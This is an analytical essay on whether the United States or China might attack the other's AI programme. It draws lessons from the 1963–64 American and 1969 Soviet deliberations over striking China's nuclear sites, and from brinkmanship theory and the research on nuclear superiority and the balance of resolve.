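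If Chinese leaders expected the race to end soon with a permanent winner, they would have taken every chip they could get. The method used earlier for American leaders gives a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 percent chance that Chinese leaders expect such a race. Perhaps 15 percent of governments that expected one would refuse the chips anyway for fear of hidden backdoors, and 50 percent of other governments would refuse them to help their own chipmakers. The refusal should then lower the observer's estimate to about 23 percent.

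We can't tell from the refusal whether China's leaders think AI will eventually decide the balance of power. A leader who expected a twenty-year contest might willingly lose two years to escape dependence on an American supplier. Xi's demand for chips and software that China can control by itself suggests he expects a long contest.

### Would crippling China's AI look like an attack on the regime?

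At a CNAS event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi and believed what American laboratories say about their technology, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". He asked why the lead had not destabilised relations more. Rinehart (2025) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that the panel left the question largely unanswered.

Chinese leaders may not believe what the laboratories say about AI, or may not think being second would be so bad. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in Chengdu in January 2026 that the contest is a marathon with a blurred finish line. According to Ma Jun's *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026), he thought the winner would be the country that spreads AI through its economy most efficiently, even if another country made the breakthrough. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI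 races* (2026) also finds that Chinese companies are concentrating on efficiency, adoption and physical products. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that rivals can copy AGI, much as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months.

Mueller's point about not destroying what you plan to copy applies to a government this confident of catching up. Sharing its own work also makes sense if it wants others to build on its technology. Xi's support for open-source AI fits that aim, as does the advice to "benefit others in order to strengthen yourself," which the Chinese commentator Tan Zhu (2026) heard from officials and company insiders.

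Alternatively, Chinese leaders may find the lead threatening and have responded by building chips because they had no better option. The Party claims that it ended a century in which stronger foreign powers humiliated China, and Chinese schoolchildren learn that backward countries get beaten. If the United States deliberately kept China backward, it would undermine that claim. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy, quoted Xi in *Qiushi* in May 2026 as saying that AI bears on whether China can seize the new technological revolution. A commentary in China-US Focus described Claude Mythos as a "strategic juncture" for breaking Western technology monopolies.

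Most of this evidence fits the confident answer better. Chinese officials have treated American export controls, the largest attempt so far to hold back their AI, as an economic and technological dispute, and have responded with trade measures and subsidies. If they had thought the controls threatened the Party's survival, they would probably have taken greater risks.

Physical destruction would differ from export controls, which leave China's own machines running. If American missiles destroyed the data centre at Horinger, the Party would have publicly failed to protect Chinese territory, which it lists among its core interests. That failure would do the Party much the same damage if the target were a steelworks. Losing the AI would matter less, because the Party's surveillance and censorship do not require the most advanced models. Sabotage that nobody outside the company noticed would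 not embarrass the Party, and Beijing could keep it secret.

China has been publicly attacked before without retaliating with force. In May 1999, American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed an outdated map, which many Chinese people did not believe. The government let crowds throw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, suspended military talks and eventually accepted compensation. But the embassy was in Europe, the PLA was far weaker then, and Chinese leaders could claim to accept that the bombing was an accident. They would find that much harder after a strike on Horinger.

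Putting the regime first can also make leaders cautious. A nuclear war would almost certainly end the Party's rule, and losing a smaller war might end it too. Leaders whose main aim is to stay in power would therefore accept a serious risk of war only if they thought they would lose power by backing down.

China's leaders could still come to see AI as decisive, perhaps quickly. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, said in December 2025 that China did not yet seem convinced of the importance of AGI. Qian quotes his warning that the later a country reaches that conclusion, the worse off it will be, which could lead to "dangerous outcomes". A leadership that changed its mind while short of chips and behind in models would face the kind of deadline that makes a preventive attack tempting. Foreign governments might notice such a change if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing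 their best models, pooled its chips for a single project, or bought every foreign chip on offer.

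## Why did Washington and Moscow not strike China's nuclear program in the 1960s?

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to test an atomic bomb soon, and President Kennedy's administration studied ways to stop it, including an attack. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official what Washington would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. Neither country attacked. This is probably the best-documented case of nuclear powers considering an attack on a rival's new weapon program.

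Historians know much more about the American deliberations than the Soviet ones. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) traces the American side through declassified papers. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) covers the Soviet side, but it relies heavily on memoirs, Russian and Chinese scholarship, and American intelligence reports because Russian and Chinese archives have released so little.

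### Kennedy's alarm

Mao Zedong ordered a full nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Quemoy and other islands near Taiwan. Soviet experts helped at first, but this cooperation began to break down in 1959, and Moscow never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Kennedy expected China to be America's main opponent from the late 1960s, and thought the bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. He reached this view before seeing any thorough analysis of what China would do with a bomb. In the earlier strike calculation, his *L* was very high, but he had little evidence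 for it.

William Foster, who ran Kennedy's arms control agency, later said that the president would "think out loud" about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. Foster had similar ideas. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a June 1963 diary entry in which he mentioned an "accidental drop", presumably of bombs. An air raid deep inside China would have been very hard to pass off as an accident.

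In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior US military officers, gave the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes on the nuclear sites, and the use of a small nuclear weapon against one target. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, advised that open military force was "unrealistic". The aim was to make China sign a test ban treaty, and LeMay thought China might sign and then cheat. The chiefs also expected China to retaliate if the United States acted alone. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

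Kennedy therefore turned to Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In July 1963 he sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to negotiate the test ban with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In a message, Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action himself to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or "accept U.S. action aimed in this direction". Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing.

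Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. He also had political reasons to refuse, since a Chinese delegation had just broken off talks with his party and he could hardly be seen plotting with Americans against another Communist country.

### Plans for an attack

The Pentagon kept planning without the Soviets. On 31 July 1963 it asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack that would delay the Chinese program as much as possible. They finished the plan in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

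Taiwan's government proposed another option in September, when Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son, suggested that Taiwanese commandos raid the sites with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to places as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in 1961. The American and Taiwanese governments still set up a joint group to study raids.

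American planners also misunderstood the targets. A bomb can use either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which is made in a large separation plant. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. They thought Baotou housed the reactor, but the plant there made nuclear fuel components. They judged the uranium plant at Lanzhou to be far from ready, but it produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A raid that destroyed only Baotou would have spared the plant that enriched the uranium for the first bomb.

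The analysts knew they were missing a lot. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24*, which the intelligence agencies wrote in 1963, admitted that the gaps in their information "remain substantial".

### Robert Johnson's studies

While the Pentagon worked on how to attack, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson studied how much a Chinese bomb would matter. His report of October 1963 concluded that it would not change the real balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, he expected China to want the bomb mostly to deter attacks on its own territory and to be very unlikely to use it first. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not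 remove "this basic asymmetry". He expected the political effects to be greater, because neighbouring countries might feel pressure to accommodate Beijing. He recommended that Washington reassure them and keep enough conventional forces nearby.

In April 1964 he finished a second, top-secret study, on whether to attack. It considered four methods:

1. an open American air attack without nuclear weapons
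2. an air attack by Taiwan
3. sabotage by agents already in China
4. a parachute drop of Taiwanese sabotage teams.

Destroying the sites completely from the air would have taken the United States too many flights, and Taiwan could not have carried out its own air attack without American help, which Washington could not have hidden. The United States had no suitable agents in China. A 100-man Taiwanese team could have done great damage but could not have destroyed a whole site.

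Johnson thought an attack would give India and perhaps Japan less reason to build their own bombs, and would deny China the prestige and protection it expected from the weapon. But the United States might not have found all the targets, and an attack would probably gain only four or five years. China would rebuild underground with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Much of the world would also condemn an unprovoked attack.

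He concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify great political costs or high military risks. But if China committed open aggression, for example in Vietnam or Laos, he thought Washington might use a covert raid as part of its response.

McGeorge Bundy was unhappy with this analysis. He and a colleague complained that a report summarising Johnson's thinking on a nuclear China "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, later argued more specifically that losing two or three of its biggest cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China, so even a small Chinese arsenal could matter a great deal. This is close to Fearon's argument that a few surviving missiles can offset a much larger arsenal, and Rathjens's objection grew stronger as China's missiles improved.

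### The decision of September 1964

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's four main security advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Satellite pictures taken in August had shown a test tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. The advisers would consider attacking the sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. Johnson agreed the same day. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China* prints the note of the advisers' meeting that the CIA director, John McCone, dictated two days later.

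They also decided to ask Moscow again about a joint warning, or even "preventive military action". Ten days later, Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for the Soviet Union or the United States.

The advisers' interest in a joint attack suggests that they still thought stopping a Chinese bomb was worth some risk, but they were unwilling to accept the risks of acting alone. The November election probably also discouraged an attack, since President Johnson was running as the candidate of peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater. Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can say how much the election mattered, and they give more weight to Johnson's determination to avoid a war with China, which also limited what he did in Vietnam.

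On 15 October CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months. China exploded its first bomb the next day. Beijing immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which fitted Robert Johnson's prediction that a nuclear-armed China would be cautious. Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded an attack before China could build missiles, but Washington refused. Some American officials remained interested in an attack. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam. He thought China's nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing in Vietnam. In 1965 navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-fire a missile from a submarine until about 15 years later.

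### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, and its dispute with the Soviet Union had become violent. On 2 March about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Mao seems to have wanted to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight, but Soviet leaders saw China as a reckless enemy. On 15 March they responded with tanks, rockets and about 10,000 artillery rounds.

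Moscow then combined offers of talks with nuclear threats. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, telephoned Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio broadcast in Mandarin that Soviet nuclear missiles had almost unlimited range and that China had none. The Soviets then denied making any threat. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, dismissed all this as "an empty show of strength".

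The Soviets made their threats harder to ignore that summer. In June they moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where the crews practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in the western region of Xinjiang. Five days later Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a mid-level State Department official. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said he couldn't predict the American response exactly, but that Washington would view a major conflict "with considerable concern" and would want to stay out.

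American officials disagreed about what the question meant. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told President Nixon that a Soviet strike was much less likely than not, and that a junior diplomat like Davydov was unlikely to know of such plans. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. In late August, American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean that crews are preparing for an attack.

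The Nixon administration chose to stay neutral between Moscow and Beijing. Kissinger thought that full support for Moscow might encourage it to attack, while openly siding with China would be "practically to declare war" on the Soviet Union. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had prepared to strike more than 130 Soviet targets if Moscow attacked, but Gerson found that the available American records do not support this. They show only a proposal to raise the alert level of American forces.

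On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders now took the danger seriously. They set up a national air defence group the same day and ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces on 28 August. City residents soon began digging shelters and storing supplies.

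Kosygin proposed a meeting while he was in Hanoi for the funeral of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. Mao agreed after several days' hesitation, and Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. But Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, came to suspect that Moscow would use the border talks to cover a surprise nuclear attack. In mid-October China's leaders left Beijing, and on 18 October the country put its nuclear forces on full alert. No attack came, and the talks opened two days later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the October alert as the only full nuclear alert in China's history. It adds that the two countries needed more than a decade to settle the dispute.

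### Did Moscow mean it, and what held it back?

The Hoover Institution says that Moscow was "seriously considering a nuclear strike". The most direct evidence comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat permanently. According to Shevchenko, Nikolai Ogarkov, who later became chief of the General Staff, opposed the idea. Ogarkov argued that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a few bombs could not destroy a country of China's size, which would go on fighting.

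Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously planned a nuclear attack and thinks their threats were meant to force China to negotiate. American intelligence reached the same conclusion in 1971. This reading is more convincing because Moscow kept offering talks, and a government that wanted surprise would have had little reason to ask several foreign parties and governments for their opinion beforehand. A conventional attack on the nuclear sites seems to have been more realistic. The CIA thought it was Moscow's most attractive military option, but still dangerous. If Moscow was never close to attacking, we can learn little from its restraint about what deterred it.

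If Moscow did consider an attack, China's nuclear weapons were probably not the main obstacle. According to the CIA, China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a surprise attack might have destroyed. Mao said in 1968 that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. China publicly threatened a long ground war instead, and most Soviet military specialists feared its army much more than its missiles. A Chinese invasion could have cut the Trans-Siberian Railway and threatened Vladivostok.

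But China's nuclear weapons may have helped deter a Soviet strike. American analysts thought Soviet planners could not be certain of destroying all of them, and even one surviving bomb might have destroyed a Soviet city. The small, vulnerable arsenal probably added to a deterrent that was mostly conventional, which is a weaker claim than the theory of the nuclear revolution would suggest.

### Why both governments held back

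The table compares the reasons for restraint. The Soviet column is less certain because it depends partly on what American analysts thought Moscow would consider.

| Reason | Washington, 1963–64 | Moscow, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful effectiveness | Air attacks needed many flights, and analysts might have missed some sites | Some Chinese weapons might have survived |
| Temporary delay | Four or five years, by Robert Johnson's estimate | China could have rebuilt |
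| Escalation | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases, and perhaps a wider war | A long ground war against a huge army |
| Outside opinion | Wide condemnation, and no Soviet partner | No American approval |
| Estimate of the threat | Fell once officials studied it | Remained high |

In Washington, the revised estimate of how China would behave probably mattered most. The problems of effectiveness, delay and escalation already existed in early 1963, when Kennedy was still keen on action. Officials then read a study arguing that China would be cautious, and Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, reported that there was now "less incentive" to attack. But a new president had also taken office, so the study can't be the whole explanation. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have ordered an attack if he had lived.

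Soviet leaders feared that millions of Chinese soldiers could cross the border, which gave them a reason to weaken China but also a reason not to provoke it.

Governments do not always hold back as they did in these cases. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons or an army that could threaten the attacker's territory the way China's army threatened Siberia.

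### What carries over to AI

American analysts misjudged China's nuclear sites even though they had photographs of them. Satellites can also photograph large data centres, but the images don't show which one is training the most advanced model or how many copies of its weights exist elsewhere. An attacker could destroy the most impressive building and miss the most important one, as a raid on Baotou would have done.

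A strike on an AI program would also only delay it, and in ordinary conditions the delay would be shorter than in China's case. Robert Johnson thought four or five years was too little to gain from a strike, and a company can now build a large data centre in under two. A delay would matter more if AI progress became as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. If AI advanced ten times faster than usual, a six-month delay would be worth five years of normal progress, about what American officials could have gained in 1964. They judged that too little to justify the risk, but they weren't afraid that China was about to overtake them.

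Gerson calls the Soviet threats of 1969 a rare case in which nuclear threats compelled a state to negotiate. But China agreed to discuss only the border, and it kept building nuclear weapons. It also suspected that the offer of talks might be a trick and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. If a government threatened to sabotage a rival's AI program unless the rival accepted limits, the rival might likewise agree to talks while hiding its program and putting its missiles on alert.

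An AI program may be most at risk of attack during a war begun for other reasons. President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear program but kept open the option of attacking it in a war with China, and McNamara wanted to use the bombing in Vietnam as an occasion to attack it. This fits Delaney's view that attacks on AI sites would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan.

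### What does not carry over

China could not retaliate against American cities in 1964 and could barely retaliate against Soviet ones in 1969. It now has hundreds of warheads, so *p*, the added chance of nuclear war, would be much higher for an attack on one of its AI sites. As Mueller argues, this risk should discourage bombing more than sabotage. Even in 1964, Robert Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible method, and hacking would not require parachuting in saboteurs.

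The United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of China when they considered attacking its nuclear program in the 1960s. China's first bomb could not give it an advantage over the United States, which already had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In a winner-take-all AI race, a rival's program would be much more dangerous. The 1960s case is therefore better evidence about whether the United States would attack a Chinese AI program that was catching up than about whether China would attack an American one that was pulling away.

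Washington and Moscow were also considering a strike on a third country's program, and each hoped that the other would cooperate or at least stay out. In an AI race between the United States and China, there is no stronger outside power. Robert Johnson's worries about allies and world opinion would still apply, but an American president could not ask China to approve a strike on its own data centres. The closest parallel would be a joint American and Chinese effort to stop a dangerous AI project in a third country.

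Finally, a nuclear test is easy to detect. Eleven of the thirteen American stations able to pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the Chinese explosion did so, and debris collected by aircraft showed within days that the bomb had used uranium. Analysts had been wrong about the date and the material, but nobody could doubt that China had tested a bomb. The test also ended most of the White House debate about attacking, because an attack could no longer stop China from getting the bomb. AI has no such marker, so a government might attack too early after mistaking an ordinary model for a decisive one, or have to reconsider an attack with every new model.

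## Which side would accept more nuclear risk?

In 1969 Soviet leaders frightened China into talks by making a nuclear attack look possible, though they may never have intended one. A government that bombed a rival's data centre, or threatened to, would start a similar contest. The danger of nuclear war would grow until one side gave way, and the side willing to accept more of it would have an advantage. Strategists call the two sides' relative willingness to accept this danger the balance of resolve.

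A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe when the country making it would be destroyed too. Schelling argued that a government can instead threaten to create a situation in which war might start without anyone choosing it, for example because a pilot strays over a border or a radar operator makes a mistake. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pictured two people roped together on a slope that gets steeper and more slippery. One can frighten the other by stepping further down, without meaning to jump. Using this strategy, known as brinkmanship, a government in a dispute over AI might move bombers closer to its rival, jam a satellite or put missiles on alert.

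The political scientist Robert Powell modeled this idea mathematically in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In his models, each government repeatedly chooses between giving in and raising the risk. If both knew exactly how much risk the other would accept, the less determined one would give in at once or never start the dispute. Dangerous crises therefore depend on uncertainty about the other side's limit. The less determined government can still win if it bluffs for longer than its opponent expects.

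### The critical risk

Let *W* be the value to a government of prevailing, *C* the value of conceding and *D* the value of nuclear war. (In the strike calculation, *W* stood for the harm from war. Here that harm is *D*, a negative number.) If the government stands firm, it faces a chance *r* of disaster and otherwise prevails, so standing firm is worth *r* × *D* + (1 − *r*) × *W*. That is better than conceding as long as

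*r* < (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *D*)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster that the government should accept.

Put *W* at 0 and *D* at −100. A defender that values losing its AI program at −40 should stand firm up to a risk of 40 / 100, or 40 percent. An attacker that values leaving the program alone at only −10 should stop at 10 percent, so it should back down first. But if the attacker revises its forecast and now values the rival's success at −60, its limit rises to 60 percent and the defender should back down first, even if neither side has any new weapons.

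The rule assumes that a government that stands firm and avoids disaster always gets its way. If a defender that avoids disaster instead has an even chance of prevailing or having to concede, its limit falls from 40 percent to 25 percent.

Leaders have talked about nuclear risk in terms like these, even though the limits may look absurdly high. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, recalled that Kennedy put the odds of the Soviets going to war over their missiles in Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even. Under the rule, a president who knowingly ran a one-in-three risk of nuclear war must have thought conceding would be at least a third as bad as the war. Kennedy probably never made that comparison, and he looked for a compromise throughout the crisis.

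### What decided crises in the past

The political scientist Richard Betts examined about a dozen Cold War crises in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to Carter's warning over the Persian Gulf in 1980. He asked whether the side with more nuclear power or the side with more at stake had prevailed, and thought neither factor explained the record well. American presidents made nuclear threats even when they expected terrible losses in a war, and sometimes over places that mattered at least as much to their opponents. Most of the threats were vague hints. Case studies like these are good evidence of what leaders worried about, but a dozen crises are too few to separate the effect of weapons from that of stakes.

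Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, statistically analyzed 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from an established database. He counted each pair of opponents once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The state with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals 53 percent of the time (about 14 successes), and the state with fewer did so 15 percent of the time (about 4). The link between nuclear superiority and success held after he controlled for conventional forces and for the possibility that states choose which crises to enter. He also found some support for the idea that political stakes matter.

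His explanation uses the critical risk. A state with more weapons could destroy more of its enemy's forces and would suffer less in a nuclear war, so *D* is less bad for it and it can accept more risk. The size of the effect depends on how much less it would suffer, as the table shows with *W* still at 0.

| Cost of conceding | Limit if nuclear war costs 100 | Limit if it costs 95 | Limit if it costs 70 |
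|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 57% |
| 60 | 60% | 63% | 86% |

In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser's main criticism was that Kroenig counts the cities and people each side would lose but doesn't answer the older argument that superiority matters little once both sides can destroy each other. If the older argument is right, a superior state belongs in the table's column for 95, whereas Kroenig's argument requires a figure closer to 70.

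Sechser and Fuhrmann, writing in the same journal issue as Kroenig, instead studied 210 compellent threats, which demand that another state change the status quo and are backed by the possibility of force. Threats by nuclear states worked about a fifth of the time and threats by other states about a third, but their main tests found no reliable difference. They think nuclear weapons are poorly suited to forcing such changes because they can't seize territory and because using them over a limited dispute would do the user too much harm.

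### The quarrel over the numbers

Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other in any kind of crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and looked only at demands for change, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But their conclusions support opposing policies, and the three scholars argued about them on an academic blog in March 2013.

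In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) criticised how Kroenig had counted his cases and noted that superior states succeeded only about half the time. They also found that his result lost statistical significance if they counted allies' weapons as part of a state's arsenal. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig (2013) replied that half was still far better than the 15 percent for inferior states. When he counted each crisis only once, the superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the 20 crises and the inferior state in 20 percent. He called it unreasonable to pool allies' weapons, because in the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States worked against its own allies, Britain and France.

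In an earlier post, Kroenig (2013) criticized the other study's data. In ten of the 29 models he counted in its online appendix, nuclear states were significantly less likely to succeed than other states. He did not believe that weakness would help a state coerce others, and attributed the result to the way the database codes threats. A reader replied that the study's main finding was the lack of a reliable pattern.

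Later researchers have mostly been more critical of Kroenig. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, called his result "extremely unrobust" and found that winning was associated with having a second-strike capability rather than a larger arsenal, though they warned that the dataset is small. Reclassifying three cases in each group would change the count from 14 successes against 4 to 11 against 7. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, wrote that statistical work on the question had produced conflicting results. According to Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, he reran Kroenig's models with better measures of force and found that superiority was not significant. Raw warhead counts can mislead. In one year the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but barely half were on missiles or bombers.

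Selection is a deeper problem for both studies. A strong state often gets what it wants without threatening anyone, so the easiest successes never enter the data. A state that gains power may also demand more. If it once demanded one island and now demands two, its success rate may stay at 50 percent even though its weapons have doubled its average gains. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva makes the same point as Sechser and Fuhrmann, that bargaining theory predicts no clear link between conventional power and the success of threats, but applies the same reasoning to their nuclear result. Downes and Glaser (2024) likewise argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both camps drew unwarranted conclusions by neglecting selection.

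Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for one answer. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises work in different ways, so a study's results depend on which crises it includes. In Debs's model, from *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (2026), a better arsenal may win a state better terms in peacetime, but only by making disaster more likely. Carnegie Endowment (2023) raises the possibility that superiority is a disadvantage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines the records on four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and the Sino-Soviet border conflict, and calls the theory behind superiority incoherent and its historical evidence selective.

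An American or Chinese leader therefore could not rely on a larger arsenal to win a confrontation over AI. The evidence that the side with more at stake wins is not much better, because researchers judge stakes partly from how hard each side fought. All these crises were about things like territory, missiles and influence over allies, rather than a rival's research program.

### What would make one side care more

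The defender has more reason to accept nuclear risk because the attack is on its own territory. A government that lets a rival bomb its territory without responding invites more attacks, and its citizens can see the damage. The attacker would lose nothing visible by leaving the site alone. The difference is much smaller in a covert operation, since a government can accept a ruined training run without admitting that it has backed down.

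A government's position in the race has less predictable effects. The leader has more to lose today, but it can usually lose part of its lead and still be ahead. A laggard that expects to be shut out permanently may think waiting would protect little, while one that expects to copy the winner has almost no reason to run a nuclear risk. The leader also has more at stake when its rival gets close, so the two governments may care most at the same moment.

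Regime type matters because leaders don't bear the same losses as their countries. An American president who loses an AI race might lose an election and would then retire comfortably. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a defeat after that would fall on somebody else. A Chinese leader has no fixed term and may think that he and his colleagues cannot safely lose power. If losing power seemed almost as bad to them as nuclear war, the highest risk of war they would accept to avoid it would approach 100 percent.

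But this reasoning applies only if backing down over AI would drive the Party from power. The Party controls the news and could present a retreat as wisdom, as it has done with earlier compromises. An American president would have to explain a destroyed data centre to a hostile press and to voters who remember how the country responded to Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001. Despite his fixed term, he might feel more pressure to escalate than a secure dictator would.

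Ownership has a weaker effect. A strike on a state laboratory is plainly an attack on the state, while a government could treat the loss of a company's building as a matter for compensation. But if missiles killed people in a building in Indiana, few Americans would care who owned it. Private ownership probably matters more before an attack. A president who wanted to end a crisis by pausing a training run would have to persuade or compel a company, its investors might sue, and the adversary might mistake the delay for defiance. Most of China's developers are private too, but Beijing could probably stop them faster.

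### An American strike on China's program

At present, the United States would probably accept less nuclear risk than China. It leads in chips and models, and its leaders bargain over chip exports, which suggests that they do not see Chinese progress in AI as a disaster. China would be defending its own territory. With the earlier numbers, the United States would accept up to about a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, and China up to about 40 percent.

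Simulations of a conflict between the United States and China by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that favours a stronger American nuclear force, fit this picture. The United States used nuclear weapons first in only about 5 percent of cases. China won 32 percent, the United States won 21 percent, and 24 percent ended in a settlement. Heritage concludes that American reluctance to escalate weakened the country's threats. The simulations are weak evidence because the results depend on the analysts' assumptions and the conflict was not about AI.

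China could also leave the hardest decision to Washington by answering with conventional missile strikes on American bases in Japan and Guam, which would be consistent with its no-first-use pledge. The president would then have to choose between accepting those losses and escalating against a country with hundreds of warheads, over a data centre that Chinese companies could rebuild.

America's larger arsenal is the main reason to doubt this ranking. If Kroenig is right, a president who expected the United States to suffer less than China in a nuclear war could accept more risk. In the table, that advantage raises a 10 percent limit on acceptable risk only to 14 percent, so it could not make up for having little at stake.

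If a Chinese laboratory seemed about to overtake the United States and Washington thought China's victory would be permanent, the highest risk of nuclear war it would accept might rise to 60 percent, or above 80 percent if it also trusted its own first strike and missile defences. Kennedy's alarm over the Chinese bomb shows that an American president can judge such a loss to be very severe before anyone has studied it.

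### A Chinese strike on America's program

If China attacked, the United States would be the one defending its territory, and it has the larger nuclear arsenal. Almost any president would feel bound to respond to missiles landing in Indiana. China seems to expect to catch up in AI, so it appears to lose little by leaving American laboratories alone. A Chinese missile strike is therefore very unlikely unless Beijing changes its mind about AI.

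If it did, Beijing would have a stronger motive to accept nuclear risk than Washington has now. It would be behind, with fewer chips, and might expect the American lead to grow until China could no longer retaliate effectively. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Brundage warns that a state which thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". A loss of 60 would then be a conservative guess.

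American determination is less certain if the attack is covert. Delaney's estimate of a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down applies to a campaign that delays American AI by at least six months, most likely without missiles. A president might accept the delay to keep the peace, particularly if the companies could recover. But if Chinese leaders attacked because they believed the first superintelligence would rule the world, the attack might convince American leaders of the same thing. Washington would then be defending both its territory and a technology it now considered decisive, and its limit could rise to 70 or 80 percent.

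In most circumstances, the country under attack would probably accept more nuclear risk than the attacker, whichever country it was. That should discourage both countries from open strikes, though an attacker that expected to lose permanently might accept as much risk as the defender, or more.

### When both sides think they care more

Each government can sincerely believe that it is the defender. China would see a strike on Horinger as an attack on a peaceful industry, while Washington could see it as protecting a balance of power that a Chinese superintelligence was about to overturn. Kroenig raised this problem about the Cuban missile crisis, asking whether the status quo was the situation just before the Soviet missiles arrived or just after. The answer determines which side was defending. The question has no neutral answer for AI either, because the technology changes the status quo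 every few months.

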